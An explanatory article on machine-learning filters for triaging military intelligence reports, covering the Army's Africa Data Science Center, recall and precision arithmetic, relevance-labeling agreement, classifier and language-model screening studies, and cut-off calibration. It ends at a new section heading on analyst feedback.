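# Machine-learning triage of military intelligence reports: how analyst feedback is meant to refine the models, and what can go wrong

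## What report triage is, and what one US Army unit has said about it

Report triage in military intelligence means deciding which incoming reports an analyst reads, in what order, and which ones the unit sets aside. Many are incident reports, short written accounts of events such as bombings, riots or troop movements. Intelligence units receive more of these than their analysts can read, and some units now use software to help them choose. The software, called a filter, scores each report for relevance, shows analysts the high-scoring ones and stores the rest, which nobody reads unless someone searches for them. Analysts mark which of the reports they saw were useful, and engineers use those marks to change how the filter scores the next batch.

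Retraining a filter in this way may improve it, as intended, but can also teach it to drop reports that matter, and the analysts who depend on it are poorly placed to notice. Armed forces have published very little about how often this happens. Most of the tested evidence comes from other fields, mainly from lawyers who use similar software to find relevant documents for lawsuits and from academic research on search engines. One US Army unit has publicly described its own system and given figures for it, which are a useful starting point partly because they are incomplete.

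### Who writes the reports and who reads them

Incident reports come from many sources. A patrol writes up an attack on its vehicles, a defense attaché passes on what a local officer told him, an allied force shares its log, and someone summarizes a story from the local press. In *207th MIB-T takes on the Army's Data Modernization Plan*, an article on the Army's website (Sibilla, 2022), battalion commander Lt. Col. Christian Gregoire says his analysts receive information from a variety of sources on top of whatever is publicly available, and that "this can be overwhelming."

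Analysts read reports to help answer a commander's questions, which are called intelligence requirements. One might be "Which armed groups could close the road from the port to the capital this month?" A report is relevant if it helps to answer a requirement, so the same account of a roadside bomb may be vital to one analyst and useless to another. The person who wrote the report often didn't know which requirement it would help to answer.

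Analysts must choose which reports to read because there are too many to read them all. At two minutes each, 3,000 reports would take one analyst 100 hours, and more would arrive in the meantime. In the Modern War Institute's *We Wanted to Implement Data-Driven Operations during an Army Exercise*, the organizers of one exercise wrote that they wanted their scenario to reflect real conditions, with posts, articles and messages arriving in too great a volume and too fast for even a large group of analysts to read in full. The Air Force faces a similar problem. *Technology Innovation and the Future of Air Force Intelligence Analysis* (Menthe, Goldfeld and colleagues, 2021), a study for the RAND Corporation, found that both the amount of intelligence collected and the demand for it had grown over two decades, while routine tasks kept analysts from larger strategic work. The study also warned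 that AI would not solve this without proper implementation and analysts with the right skills and training.

A unit without a filter is therefore still doing triage. Its analysts read subject lines, search for keywords, favor the senders they trust, and stop when the shift ends. They miss things too, and nobody counts what they miss. A fair evaluation would compare a filter with this hurried human sorting, because no unit has someone who reads every report carefully.

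Software takes over part of the sorting by imitating how people do it. GovCIO Media's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis* quotes an official who described the usual method. A trained person labels some of the documents in a very large pile as important or unimportant. A machine-learning model, a program that finds statistical patterns in examples, learns what separates the two groups and then sorts the rest of the pile far faster than a person could.

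### The Africa Data Science Center

The Army's 207th Military Intelligence Brigade-Theater collects and analyzes intelligence for the Army's headquarters for Africa, in Vicenza, Italy, and for U.S. Africa Command, which directs American military operations on the continent. In 2018 the brigade started a pilot project, the Africa Data Science Center, to apply data science to its reports. The U.S. Army's *207th Military Intelligence Brigade* (2019) records a ribbon-cutting in March 2019, during a week of leadership training in Vicenza. The host was the 522nd Military Intelligence Battalion, the brigade's operations battalion, which Gregoire later commanded.

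Sibilla lists the office's staff as two data scientists, one data engineer and an officer-in-charge, Warrant Officer Christopher Poles, who managed what she calls a small team of contractors. The fullest account of their work comes from a talk that the brigade's commander, Col. Mark Denton, gave in October 2022 at the annual meeting of the Association of the U.S. Army in Washington. The newspaper Army Times reported the talk. Denton showed a map of Africa with overlapping purple bubbles covering large areas. Each bubble was a report of a "conflict event," such as a bombing or a riot, and he called them together "the chaos coming in that the analyst needs to make sense of."

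An analyst first told the data scientists what the command needed to know, and together they settled which questions the available data could answer and what form the answers should take. The data scientists then wrote the code to query the data. Analysts sorted text reports into categories, and the center automated that sorting with machine learning and natural language processing, a set of techniques for handling ordinary written language by computer. The result was a readable summary, with charts and maps where they helped. Poles told Sibilla that having the two groups side by side produced "constant learning on both sides," since the scientists came to understand the analysts' job and taught them methods in return. This matters a good deal for a filter because the people who write the code have to learn from someone what "relevant" means.

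After the system delivered its summaries, users could tell it what had been useful and what had not. Denton expected this feedback to make the models more accurate and efficient over time, but Army Times gives no before-and-after figures and does not describe how the feedback changed the models.

Denton said in the talk that the system could "easily consolidate 3,000 reports in a matter of seconds," but that measures speed, not whether the system picked out the right reports. A more relevant figure from the talk, reported by Army Times, is that users saw a 70–90% reduction in irrelevant reports returned from searches during the pilot.

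In October 2022 the center served only U.S. Africa Command's projects, but the Army wanted more of this work. Denton said that other combatant commands and intelligence commanders were building their own tools. The plan was to link Army intelligence across regions in a "hub and spoke" arrangement, so that an analyst working on one region could find patterns in, or pull data from, another.

The House Armed Services Committee had already praised the center in House Report 117-118, *National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2022* (2021), which accompanied that year's defense policy bill. In the passages that Sibilla quotes, the committee commended the center as "a model for the innovation needed" to modernize the Department of Defense, and called its work invaluable in helping U.S. Africa Command understand what "near-peer" adversaries (rivals of roughly comparable strength) were doing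 in Africa. The praise probably grew out of an amendment by Representative Joseph Morelle. In a list published for the committee's session on the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) describes the amendment as directing the Army to brief on how its other regional elements could adopt the center's best practices.

All of these accounts come from people with a stake in the project. Denton commanded the brigade, Gregoire the battalion, and Poles the office. Maj. Gen. Todd Wasmund, who shared the stage with Denton, led the headquarters that received the center's products. The committee's quoted praise includes no measurements. No error rate for the center's tools appears to have been published, nor any description of how the Army tested them. The latest known public account that names the center is from October 2022, so it is unclear whether the pilot closed, grew or merged into another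 office.

### What a 70–90% reduction leaves open

A cut of that size in irrelevant results may have been a large gain, but that depends on what happened to the relevant reports.

Suppose 3,000 reports arrive and 60 of them bear on an analyst's requirement. The prevalence, which is the share of all incoming reports that are relevant, is then 2%. Low prevalence makes some familiar measures useless. For example, a filter that discarded every report would be 98% accurate, because it would be right about the 2,940 irrelevant ones.

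The analyst's search returns 600 reports, including 50 of the 60 relevant ones. Precision is the share of returned reports that are relevant, here 50 out of 600, or about 8%. Recall is the share of all relevant reports that the search returns, here 50 out of 60, or 83%. The search has missed ten relevant reports, and the analyst has 550 irrelevant ones to sort through.

Now the unit adds a filter that removes 80% (the middle of the range Army Times reported) of those 550 irrelevant reports, leaving 110. The table shows three ways this could happen.

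| | Relevant reports shown | Irrelevant reports shown | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with no filter | 50 | 550 | 8% | 83% |
| Filter keeps all 50 relevant reports | 50 | 110 | 31% | 83% |
| Filter keeps 30 of the 50 | 30 | 110 | 21% | 50% |
| Software deletes 80% of results at random | 10 | 110 | 8% | 17% |

The reduction in irrelevant reports is 80% in each of the last three rows. In the best of them, the analyst loses no relevant reports and reads 160 reports instead of 600. In the next, the analyst loses 20 relevant reports and sees only half of what the unit holds on the question. The last row, where results are deleted blindly, is absurd, and there is no reason to think that the center built anything like it. But we can't rule it out from the published figure, because blind deletion would produce the same number.

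An analyst's own impression would not show whether the filter is losing relevant reports either. With the filter that loses 20 relevant reports, about one report in five on the screen is useful, up from one in twelve, so the work goes faster and feels better. The analyst can't see that the 20 reports are missing, and can give feedback only on what is on the screen. To find them, somebody has to read a sample of what the filter set aside.

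The range is also wide. In this example, a 90% cut leaves 55 irrelevant reports and a 70% cut leaves 165, three times as many. Army Times does not explain whether the reduction varied between users, kinds of search or stages of the pilot. It also does not identify who decided that a report was irrelevant or describe the older searches. If those were crude keyword searches, a large reduction would not be hard to get.

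The figure concerns searches, which counts in the center's favor because an analyst who finds too little can reword the query and try again. When a filter sorts incoming reports before anyone searches, analysts get no such sign that something may be missing. If the center's tools worked mainly as a search aid, a dropped report was easier to recover than it would be from an automatic queue. The public accounts mention both searching and automatic categorization but don't make clear how the two fitted together.

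### Tools and plans in 2026

The Army's headquarters for Africa, now the Southern European Task Force, Africa, has a newer data team. Chase (2026) reports in *SETAF-AF team drives bottom-up innovation, transforms operational data management* that the team began in February 2025 with three people, a limited budget and no dedicated engineers. The headquarters had just finished a long operation across several commands' territories, and a review afterwards found its information scattered among slide decks and inconsistent network drives. Lt. Col. Kevin Ong, who led the team, said there was no central place to establish what was true. His team studied how U.S. Indo-Pacific Command and U.S. Central Command handled their data and borrowed from their methods.

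Chase does not mention the Africa Data Science Center. That is odd, because the center had worked for the same headquarters, from the same city, and Congress had held it up as a model for the rest of the Army. The center may have closed by then, or its tools may have stayed in the intelligence brigade and never reached Ong's team, which came out of the operations staff. There is no public sign that the newer team inherited the center's models or its store of analyst feedback.

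Within about a year the team had built or adapted roughly a dozen tools. Smart Search lets staff query the command's classified documents without exposing them to outside AI models, and other commands have developed their own versions. Scribe transcribes meetings and lists the resulting tasks. Another tool ranks courses of action for the commander using live data. The tools closest to triage are those that, in Ong's words, "flag important activity in near real time, cutting analyst time from hours to minutes." In December 2025 the team became a permanent office, the Operations Data Division, and by April 2026 it had five people.

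The published evidence has changed little since 2022. Chase reports that work that once took hours or days now takes minutes, but these claims rest on the command's own account, and he does not say how much important activity the tools failed to flag. He writes that the software gathers data and finds patterns while the user "reviews, interprets and decides". This gives limited assurance about a flagging tool, because the user reviews what the tool has flagged.

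The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and electronic signals, faces the same problem on a far larger scale. In 2024 its director, Gen. Timothy Haugh, said that more than 7,000 of its analysts had begun using generative AI tools, which write text, over the previous year. Defense One (2024), a defense news site, quoted him as saying that the workforce's feedback was "overwhelmingly positive." As the example above showed, however, users' satisfaction can rise while recall falls. By September 2026 the agency was talking about triage directly. In Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, David Imbordino, the head of its cybersecurity directorate, said that the agency was looking at how to use AI "where we could triage so much more." He expected analysts to evaluate scattered pieces of information much faster than the days or weeks the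 job can take now, but he offered no results.

Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser on the Army's intelligence staff, is more guarded about what comes after triage. In November remarks reported in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026), he said that AI had proved its worth in automated target recognition and that it speeds up research and data queries. But he said automated analysis had been continuously overpromised and "doesn't exist today." On this view, software can retrieve and sort reports, while people analyze them. That division of labor is sensible, but it relies heavily on the retrieval and sorting, because people can only analyze the reports that reach them.

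Many Army units cannot yet use such tools well. Myers (2026), in *The Army wants its units to use more data*, reported in November that many are not built to use more data. An advocate of digital reform, writing in War on the Rocks about the first operational data team the Army Reserve deployed, found real value in logistics but said the Army is still far from having a digitally competent force. The Army has set up a new data operations center, whose tasks include breaking up data silos (stores of information that other offices cannot reach), according to SlashGear's *The US Army Is Testing A New Way To Quickly Handle Data*.

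Silos limit any filter, because software cannot score a report it never receives. Suppose that in the earlier example another 20 relevant reports were on a network drive that the search tool could not reach. The command would then hold 80 relevant reports, and a search that found 50 of them would have a recall of 62.5%. A test that covered only the 3,000 reports in the system would still show a recall of 83%.

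## Defining relevance and building the first filter

The recall figures in the last example could be calculated only because the relevant reports were already known. A real unit has to decide what counts as relevant before it builds a filter. The filter learns relevance from written instructions, reports that people have labeled, or both, so unclear instructions or inconsistent labels will make its scores less reliable.

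### From a requirement to written criteria

The US Army teaches this step with an example in its manual on intelligence analysis, *ATP 2-33.4* (2020). A division commander has three requirements: to know whether an enemy division will send its tank brigade south to exploit a breakthrough, where that division's rocket-launcher battalion is, and where displaced civilians will slow American forces moving north. Six reports arrive in an hour. Analysts working on the first two requirements keep four of them: a sighting of two rocket launchers on a road, a count of about 30 tanks in convoy, word from several sources that a tank brigade is preparing to advance, and the detection of air defense units near a possible headquarters and artillery site. They discard the reports of an enemy attack on a hilltop in a neighboring sector and of harassing small-arms fire along the American forward line.

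None of the three requirements mentions air defense, but the analysts keep that report because air defense units usually protect something, in this case perhaps the artillery the analysts are looking for. The small-arms fire is less clear-cut. The Army says it discards that report because it does not relate to the requirements, but according to one of the reports the analysts kept, the tank brigade hopes to exploit a breakthrough at those same forward positions. Another analyst could reasonably take the shooting for a probe and keep the report, and the two analysts would then be applying different unwritten rules.

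Written criteria make such rules explicit. For the earlier requirement about armed groups closing the port road, a first draft might include any report of armed men, explosives or checkpoints within 20 kilometers of the road, and any report from anywhere about the strength, money or intentions of groups known to operate there. It might exclude robberies by lone criminals, unarmed protests, and events more than 45 days old unless they show how a group fights. The draft also needs a date and a named owner, because relevance changes with the situation.

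Writing down a few exclusions is worthwhile because it takes little effort and may improve the filter. In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) tested 22 language models on choosing papers for a systematic review, an exhaustive survey of the published research on one question. They scored the models on F2, a measure that combines precision and recall but weights recall more heavily. Asking a model whether a paper met the inclusion criteria raised F2 by 17% over a generic question, and asking it to consider reasons for exclusion as well brought the gain to 28.8%. The models were screening scientific abstracts, and nobody has shown that the result carries over to incident reports.

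A report's relevance also has to be judged separately from whether anyone believes it. The Army rates each source's reliability from A to F and each item's accuracy from 1 to 6. An F6 rating means nobody has a basis for judging either, and the Army manual encourages analysts to read such reports anyway because later information may confirm them. The manual also lets analysts weigh reliability while they screen, which mixes the two judgments a little. Marking a report "not useful" because the source seems to be lying mixes them further.

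This confusion does lasting damage to a filter. Suppose an analyst rejects a report about a militia massing near the port road because the informant has a poor record. The training data pairs the militia's name and the road with a "no," and the filter will give lower scores to trustworthy reports that use the same words. A labeling form should therefore have separate fields for whether the report bears on the requirement and whether the analyst believes it, and only the first should train the filter. Analysts can already record the second using the Army's letter-and-number rating.

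### Giving two analysts the same reports

Once a draft of the criteria exists, two analysts should apply it to the same few hundred reports without conferring. The usual measure of how well they agree is Cohen's kappa. It compares the agreement they reached, p_o, with the agreement p_e that chance would produce if each had kept the same number of reports but picked them at random:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

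Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

A real case shows the arithmetic. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, had 1,131 scientific abstracts screened twice, once by the leader of the review and once by four student assistants who divided the pile between them. All five people had first labeled 28 practice records, discussed their differences and revised the written criteria. The published figures imply these counts:

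| | Assistants kept | Assistants rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader kept | 339 | 138 | 477 |
| Leader rejected | 170 | 484 | 654 |
| Total | 509 | 622 | 1,131 |

The leader and the assistants agreed on 339 + 484 = 823 records, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.728. The leader kept 42.2% of the records and the assistants 45.0%, so by chance they would both keep 0.422 × 0.450 = 19.0% and both reject 0.578 × 0.550 = 31.8%. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is therefore 0.508, and kappa is (0.728 − 0.508) / (1 − 0.508), or about 0.45. This means that even after a practice round and a rewritten manual, they achieved less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

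Raw agreement is even more misleading when relevant reports are rare. Suppose two analysts label 3,000 reports and each marks 60 as relevant, but only 30 reports are marked by both. They agree on 98% of the reports, but nearly all of those are reports both rejected. Kappa is 0.49. A third measure, overlap, divides the number of reports both called relevant by the number at least one did, which here is 30 out of 90, or 0.33. Overlap ignores the reports both rejected, and researchers who study search engines generally prefer it.

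People often disagree about which documents are relevant. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) found overlaps of between 0.42 and 0.49 for pairs of assessors who judged the same documents against the same topics. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with newer material and found an overlap of only 0.15. In both studies, however, if one search system beat another by the first assessor's judgments, it usually did so by the second's as well. A unit can therefore use one analyst's labels to choose between two filters, but it should be cautious about using them to claim that the better filter finds, say, 90% of relevant reports.

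Legal reviewers disagree about relevance just as much. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalyzed a test by the law firm Redgrave LLP on 45,004 documents about opioid marketing. Junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that a senior expert judged relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the juniors had accepted. The paper also collected earlier figures, in which pairs of professional reviewers, among them retired analysts, had overlaps of 0.16 to 0.35. Even one archivist's judgments of the same records at two different times overlapped by only 0.60 to 0.81.

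The 34% limits the recall that software can appear to achieve. If the juniors make the final decisions and the expert grades them, measured recall cannot exceed about two-thirds, however good the search tool is. A filter trained on one analyst's judgments and tested against another's will have the same limit, and its builders may spend months trying to fix the software when the fault lies in the criteria.

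When two analysts disagree, they should go through the disputed reports one by one. Some disputes will be slips. Many will expose a gap in the criteria, which the owner of the requirement can close. The rest are differences of judgment, and for these it is safer to label a report relevant if either analyst wants it. In the study by Figalová and colleagues, the leader found 262 of the 316 papers that later proved eligible and the assistants found 260, but together they found 310. Combining their selections meant reading 647 papers in full, rather than 477 or 509. The 316 include only papers that at least one of four screeners had selected for full reading, so the true shares found are probably somewhat lower.

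### Keywords and word weights

The simplest filter passes only reports that contain a listed keyword or a combination such as "checkpoint" and "port road." Anyone can read the list and see why a report passed. But a search for rocket launchers would miss the air defense report in the Army's example, and a report that mentions the port road only to say that traffic is normal would pass. In *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025), hand-written queries found about 72% of the relevant studies in one test collection, and only about 3% of the results were relevant. Those queries searched for scientific papers, whose authors have more reason to use standard terms than soldiers and informants do.

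A more flexible method, term frequency–inverse document frequency (TF-IDF), gives every word a weight. The weight is the number of times the word appears in a report multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of reports in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. *Improving Operational Reporting with Artificial Intelligence* (Bailey, 2020), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, gives the example of a report in which "Afghanistan" appears 12 times. If all 100 reports in the collection mention Afghanistan, the word scores 12 × log₁₀(100/100) = 0, because it does not help distinguish one report from another. If a higher headquarters then adds 100 reports from Iraq that never mention Afghanistan, the score rises to 12 × log₁₀(200/100), or about 3.6.

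A linear classifier turns these numbers into a relevance score. It learns from the labeled reports how much each word should count for or against relevance, and it adds up the results. For a report of armed men at a road checkpoint near a market, "checkpoint" might contribute +1.8, "road" +0.9 and "market" −0.4. These are added to a starting value of −3.5, which is negative because most reports are irrelevant, giving a total of −1.2. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−total)), converts this into a probability of 23%. The method is fast, runs on an ordinary computer, and lets an engineer see which words most affected the score. But it ignores word order, so "the militia attacked the police" and "the police attacked the militia" get the same score, and a group's name adds nothing to the total if it never appeared in the training reports.

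Bailey, an Army major, wanted to help special operations units, which write many narrative reports and have few people to read them. Bailey's thesis groups similar reports, so that a planner who finds one useful report can read its neighbors, but it does not build a relevance filter. Bailey treated each document as a list of word counts and compared every pair among 2,225 BBC news articles, about 2.5 million pairs. Similar pairs came from the same news category more often than chance would explain. With TF-IDF weights, the best measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two documents use words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. It took under seven seconds, while a rival method took about 20 minutes.

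A second trial used 100 articles that contained the words "China" and "military." Bailey drew them as a network, linking only pairs whose similarity was unusually high. One cluster of 17 articles covered the border dispute between China and India, and a reader could get the gist of these articles from 35 automatically chosen keywords.

These results are encouraging, but the test material was easier than military reports. Telling sport from business is simple compared with telling two militias apart in reports that are all about violence in one province. Bailey calls the lack of real military reports a major limitation and lists the problems they would pose. The standard cleaning step removes numbers, which turns "MI-38," a Russian helicopter, into "MI." Hezbollah, Hizbullah and Hizballah count as three unrelated words. Map grid references need special handling. The network drawing also left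 out every article without a close neighbor, to keep the picture simple. That would be dangerous in triage, where a report that resembles no other may be the first sign of something new. Bailey notes that such articles could be useful in a real analysis.

### The search for one military technology

The closest published test of a classifier on defense material is in an older paper, *Exploratory Analysis of Highly Heterogeneous Document Collections* (Maiya, Thompson and colleagues, 2013). The paper came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that serves the US government. The sponsor, an unnamed agency, wanted to find files about a sensitive military technology on computers used by about 11 people. There were 30,128 files, including reports, spreadsheets, web pages and emails. Two of the agency's analysts had searched them with keywords, as they normally did, which took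 14 person-hours and produced 30 files. A subject expert later judged 25 of these relevant.

The linear classifier found 18 of the 25 in seconds with no false hits, which is 100% precision and 72% recall. The researchers found the other seven in under half an hour with the system's other tools, such as a search for telltale terms and a view of the folders containing the files. One of the seven was a picture with no text, and another was a five-sentence email that the expert considered critical. Incident reports are often about that length, which leaves a word-counting classifier few words to count.

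Maiya and colleagues blame most of the misses on their training data, because "political complications" had left them with only 51 examples of relevant files. More examples would probably have helped, since a classifier cannot give weight to a term it has never seen in a relevant file. The 72% recall is based only on the 25 relevant files that somebody found. Nobody read the other 30,098 files in full, so the true recall could be lower.

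Collecting 50 relevant examples can also be slow. If 2% of incoming reports are relevant, analysts labeling a random sample would have to read about 2,500 reports, which would take more than 80 hours at two minutes each. Units can shorten this by searching for likely examples first, but then the filter learns mainly from the kind of report that analysts already knew how to find.

### Methods that start from meaning

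Text embeddings make the filter less dependent on exact wording. A neural network trained on a very large amount of text converts each report into a list of several hundred numbers, with similar lists for passages that have similar meanings. The filter can score a report by its closeness to the written requirement or to known relevant reports, or it can feed the numbers to a linear classifier in place of word counts. "Gunmen blocked the highway" and "armed men closed the road" then get similar lists although they share hardly any words. Matching by general meaning also causes the typical errors. A report that the road is open gets a similar list to a report that it is closed, since both are about the road, and small but decisive details such as a date, a unit number or an unfamiliar village name may barely change the score.

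A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can assess whether a report is relevant directly from the written criteria. *Beyond the Bar* (2024) describes an early trial of this approach in a live lawsuit, using the same kind of instructions that lawyers write for human reviewers. The unit can start without labeled reports, but still needs them to measure how well the model performs. In principle, the model can also infer the link between air defense and hidden artillery. Figalová and colleagues list its likely mistakes: misreading the text, applying a rule too strictly or too loosely, giving too much weight to a prominent word, and ignoring the instruction to keep doubtful cases.

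### How much language models find

Published tests of language models as relevance screeners come almost entirely from systematic reviews and lawsuits, and none on military incident reports appears to be public. The task is similar to screening incident reports because the model judges a text against written criteria and a miss is worse than a false alarm. But incident reports are often terse and full of abbreviations, whereas scientific abstracts are edited prose with a standard structure.

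On medical reviews, recall has mostly been high. In *Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews* (2025), GPT-4o found 85% of the relevant studies across five clinical questions, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each found 94%. But Claude correctly rejected only 80% of the irrelevant studies, compared with 97% for GPT-4o. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (2026), Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found between 90% and 100% of the relevant studies in each of five reviews, and Qwen 2.5 found between 77% and 89%. One of those reviews had only 20 relevant studies, so each missed study lowers its recall by five percentage points.

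A filter's measured recall also depends on which human decision counts as correct. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* (2025), GPT-4o kept every study that the reviewers accepted after reading it in full. Its recall ranged from 58% to 100% when measured against the studies that the same reviewers had kept in their initial screening.

Rare targets seem to be harder to find. In one review tested in *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025), 71 of 7,741 papers (0.9%) were relevant, and most models were good at rejecting irrelevant papers but often missed the relevant ones. This test is closer to an intelligence unit's situation than most of the others. Training on labeled examples may help. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) further trained a small model on people's decisions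 for one review. Among 8,277 studies, it found 91% of those the human coder had kept, and it gave the same answers on every run. A model of that size would also fit on a unit's own computers.

The test by Figalová and colleagues is useful because it compares people and newer models on a question that takes some judgment, namely whether a study treats a person's gaze as carrying social meaning. They ran the models in March 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

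| Screener | Share of 1,131 records kept | Share of 316 eligible papers found |
|---|---|---|
| Leader of the review | 42% | 83% |
| Four assistants | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4, about 100 records at a time | 44% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4, all records at once | 35% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1, about 100 at a time | 57% | 84% |
| Gemini 3, about 100 at a time | 63% | 77% |
| Gemini 3, all records at once | 59% | 66% |

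GPT-5.4 did about as well as the people when it received the records in batches, but much worse when it received them in a single file. The study cannot prove that file size was the cause, since other things varied too, but a unit that tests a model one way and runs it another way doesn't know how well its filter works in use. Repeating the GPT-5.4 batch run with identical instructions changed the decision on 94 records. Recall hardly changed, but 29 of the 316 eligible papers got through in only one of the two runs. If these had been intelligence reports, whether an analyst saw them would have depended partly on chance.

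Recall can also be lower on a large collection than on a small test set. Zabaleta and Lin combined the votes of several models and reached 100% recall on their evaluation set, which came from a labeled sample containing only 52 relevant papers. They then applied the same combination to about 41,000 more records, checked 500 of the 36,816 it rejected, and found that two were relevant. That rate suggests roughly 150 missed papers against 1,767 found, or a recall of about 92%, although an estimate based on two papers is very rough.

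Redgrave's test produced the most striking comparison in favor of language models. Its language-model tool had a recall of 87.7% and a precision of 28.6%, while a team of lawyers using an older learning tool had a recall of 64.4% and a precision of 39.2%. Cormack and Grossman argue that the two recall figures measure different things. The older process counted a document only if a junior lawyer also approved it, so it ran into the ceiling described earlier. The language model's choices were not checked this way. With the lawyers' check applied to both, recall was 64% for the older tool and 59.5% for the language model. Without it, recall was 97.2% for the older tool and 88% for the language model, though reaching 97.2% would have required far too much reading.

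Cormack and Grossman also trained a classifier of a type they had designed a decade earlier on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' labels. It performed about as well as the language model and took eight seconds to train and run once the documents were in numerical form. They have a stake in their own method, and the comparison rests on one expert's view of 1,000 documents, of which 73 were relevant. But their argument about the lawyers' check is sound, and it weakens the case for buying a language model based on the headline figures. A unit with a couple of thousand labeled reports should try this kind of classifier first, while a unit with none, or with a requirement that has just changed, has more reason to start with a language model.

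### Ranking reports or hiding them

Whichever method produces the scores, the unit must decide whether to rank all the reports and let analysts read down from the top, or set a cut-off and hide everything below it. Some defense tools clearly hide low-scoring reports. Albert, Maiya and colleagues' *IDATA Overview* describes a later version of the 2013 system, which identifies what matters to the decision maker and "discards everything else."

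Ranking reports is more forgiving than hiding the low-scoring ones, because an analyst with spare time may still reach a report that was scored too low. In practice nobody reads the whole list, so the cut-off is wherever the analyst stops. Analysts stop earlier in the list on the busiest days, when a missed report may matter most. Hiding low-scoring reports gives analysts a queue they can finish and leaves a definite set of discarded reports for someone to check later. With ranking, the unit has to log which reports each analyst opened to know which ones went unread.

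A new filter should normally start by ranking reports, since the unit does not yet know what the filter misses. Ranking requires finely graded scores, which classifiers supply but many language-model tools do not. Cormack and Grossman found only two workable settings, strict and liberal, in the tool that Redgrave tested, and no principled way to choose between them. The legal-technology columnist Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR* (2026), calls the tool's output "entirely binary."

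The choice of cut-off can greatly affect the reading load. When Zabaleta and Lin required 100% recall in their evaluation set, each relevant abstract came with about 2.6 irrelevant ones. Lowering the requirement to 98% reduced that to about 1.4. Whether that reduction justifies missing one relevant item in 50 depends on the consequences of a miss.

### Setting the cut-off

A simple rule follows from comparing two costs. Let p be the probability that a report is relevant, c the cost of reading it, and m the cost of missing it if it is relevant. Showing the report costs c for certain. Hiding it costs nothing if it is irrelevant and m if it is relevant, which on average comes to p × m. Showing is cheaper when c is less than p × m, so the unit should show the report if

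p > c / m

Suppose a report takes two minutes to read, and the staff judge that missing a typical relevant report does as much harm as wasting 200 minutes. The filter should then show reports whose probability of being relevant is above 2/200, or 1%. It shows the checkpoint report, which has a probability of 23%, because hiding it would save two minutes but do as much harm, on average, as wasting 46. It hides a report with a probability of 0.4%, because the average harm is equivalent to only 0.8 wasted minutes, less than the two minutes saved.

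The 1% cut-off is lower than most people would guess. A filter that shows only reports "more likely relevant than not" has a cut-off of 50%, which makes sense only if missing a relevant report does no more harm than losing four minutes of reading time. Where 2% of all reports are relevant, an unscored report has a 2% chance of being relevant, which is already above the 1% cut-off. On these figures, a unit without a filter ought to read every report, if it had the time.

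A unit usually does not have time to read every report worth reading. With 20 analyst-hours for 3,000 reports, at two minutes each, it can read 600. If the 600th report in the ranking has a 4% probability of being relevant, stopping there treats missing a relevant report as equivalent to losing 2/0.04 = 50 minutes of analyst time, whatever the staff believe. Showing the commander that figure is a good way to start a discussion about whether the unit needs more readers.

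The rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the reports scored at 5% are relevant. If the filter scores 1,000 reports at 0.5% when 3% are relevant, a cut-off of 1% hides all of them, including 30 relevant ones. By the staff's valuation, missing those 30 is as bad as losing 6,000 minutes, while reading all 1,000 reports would have taken 2,000.

Classifiers are often poorly calibrated, sometimes because of engineers' design choices. Maiya and colleagues used a classifier whose raw score measures a file's distance from a dividing line, not a probability. They also balanced their training set, because a classifier trained almost entirely on irrelevant files tends to miss the rare relevant ones. But balancing inflates any probability derived from the scores. If half of the training reports are relevant and only 2% of real ones are, a score of 50% corresponds to a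 true probability of about 2%, and a cut-off meant to be 1% would need to be set at a score of about 33%. This correction assumes that the engineers drew both the relevant and the irrelevant training reports at random. Asking a language model how confident it is doesn't solve the problem either. In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, the models' confidence was a weak guide to whether they were right.

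Engineers can check calibration by grouping labeled reports by score and counting the relevant ones in each group. The check is least reliable near a low cut-off, where it matters most, because few reports there are relevant. In a group where 1% are relevant, a sample of 500 labeled reports will contain about five relevant ones.

The rule's other weakness is that it treats every miss as equally harmful. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* says that a missed study generally counts as worse than a false alarm, and one average for all misses may be good enough for that work, but it isn't for an intelligence unit. Suppose 99% of relevant reports are routine, and missing one loses 100 minutes, while 1% are warnings of an attack, and missing one loses 10,000. The average loss is about 200 minutes, so the cut-off is again 1%. Now suppose a report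 has a 0.5% chance of being relevant, and would be a warning if it were. The filter hides it, although hiding it loses 50 minutes on average and reading it takes two. The right cut-off is 0.02% for such reports and 2% for routine ones, so the single cut-off also wastes time on routine reports that are not worth reading.

The unit can reduce this problem by giving each requirement its own filter and cut-off, so that warnings of attack aren't judged by the same cut-off as routine questions about traffic. It can also write rules that override the score, such as always showing a report that names one of its own bases or convoy routes. These rules are crude and will bring in some irrelevant reports, but they are useful because the gravest events are also the rarest, and a unit that has never had a report of one has no examples to train a filter on.

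## How analysts' feedback retrains the filter

A filter's first version is built from written criteria and perhaps a few hundred labeled reports. Once analysts start using it, they judge more reports every week, and a unit that records those judgments can train later versions on them. The Africa Data Science Center collected such feedback, though the public accounts don't explain how the feedback affected the models. The retraining methods are old and well described, but researchers have tested them mainly on news stories, legal documents and tweets, so the figures below all come from outside military reporting.

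### From a mark to a new version

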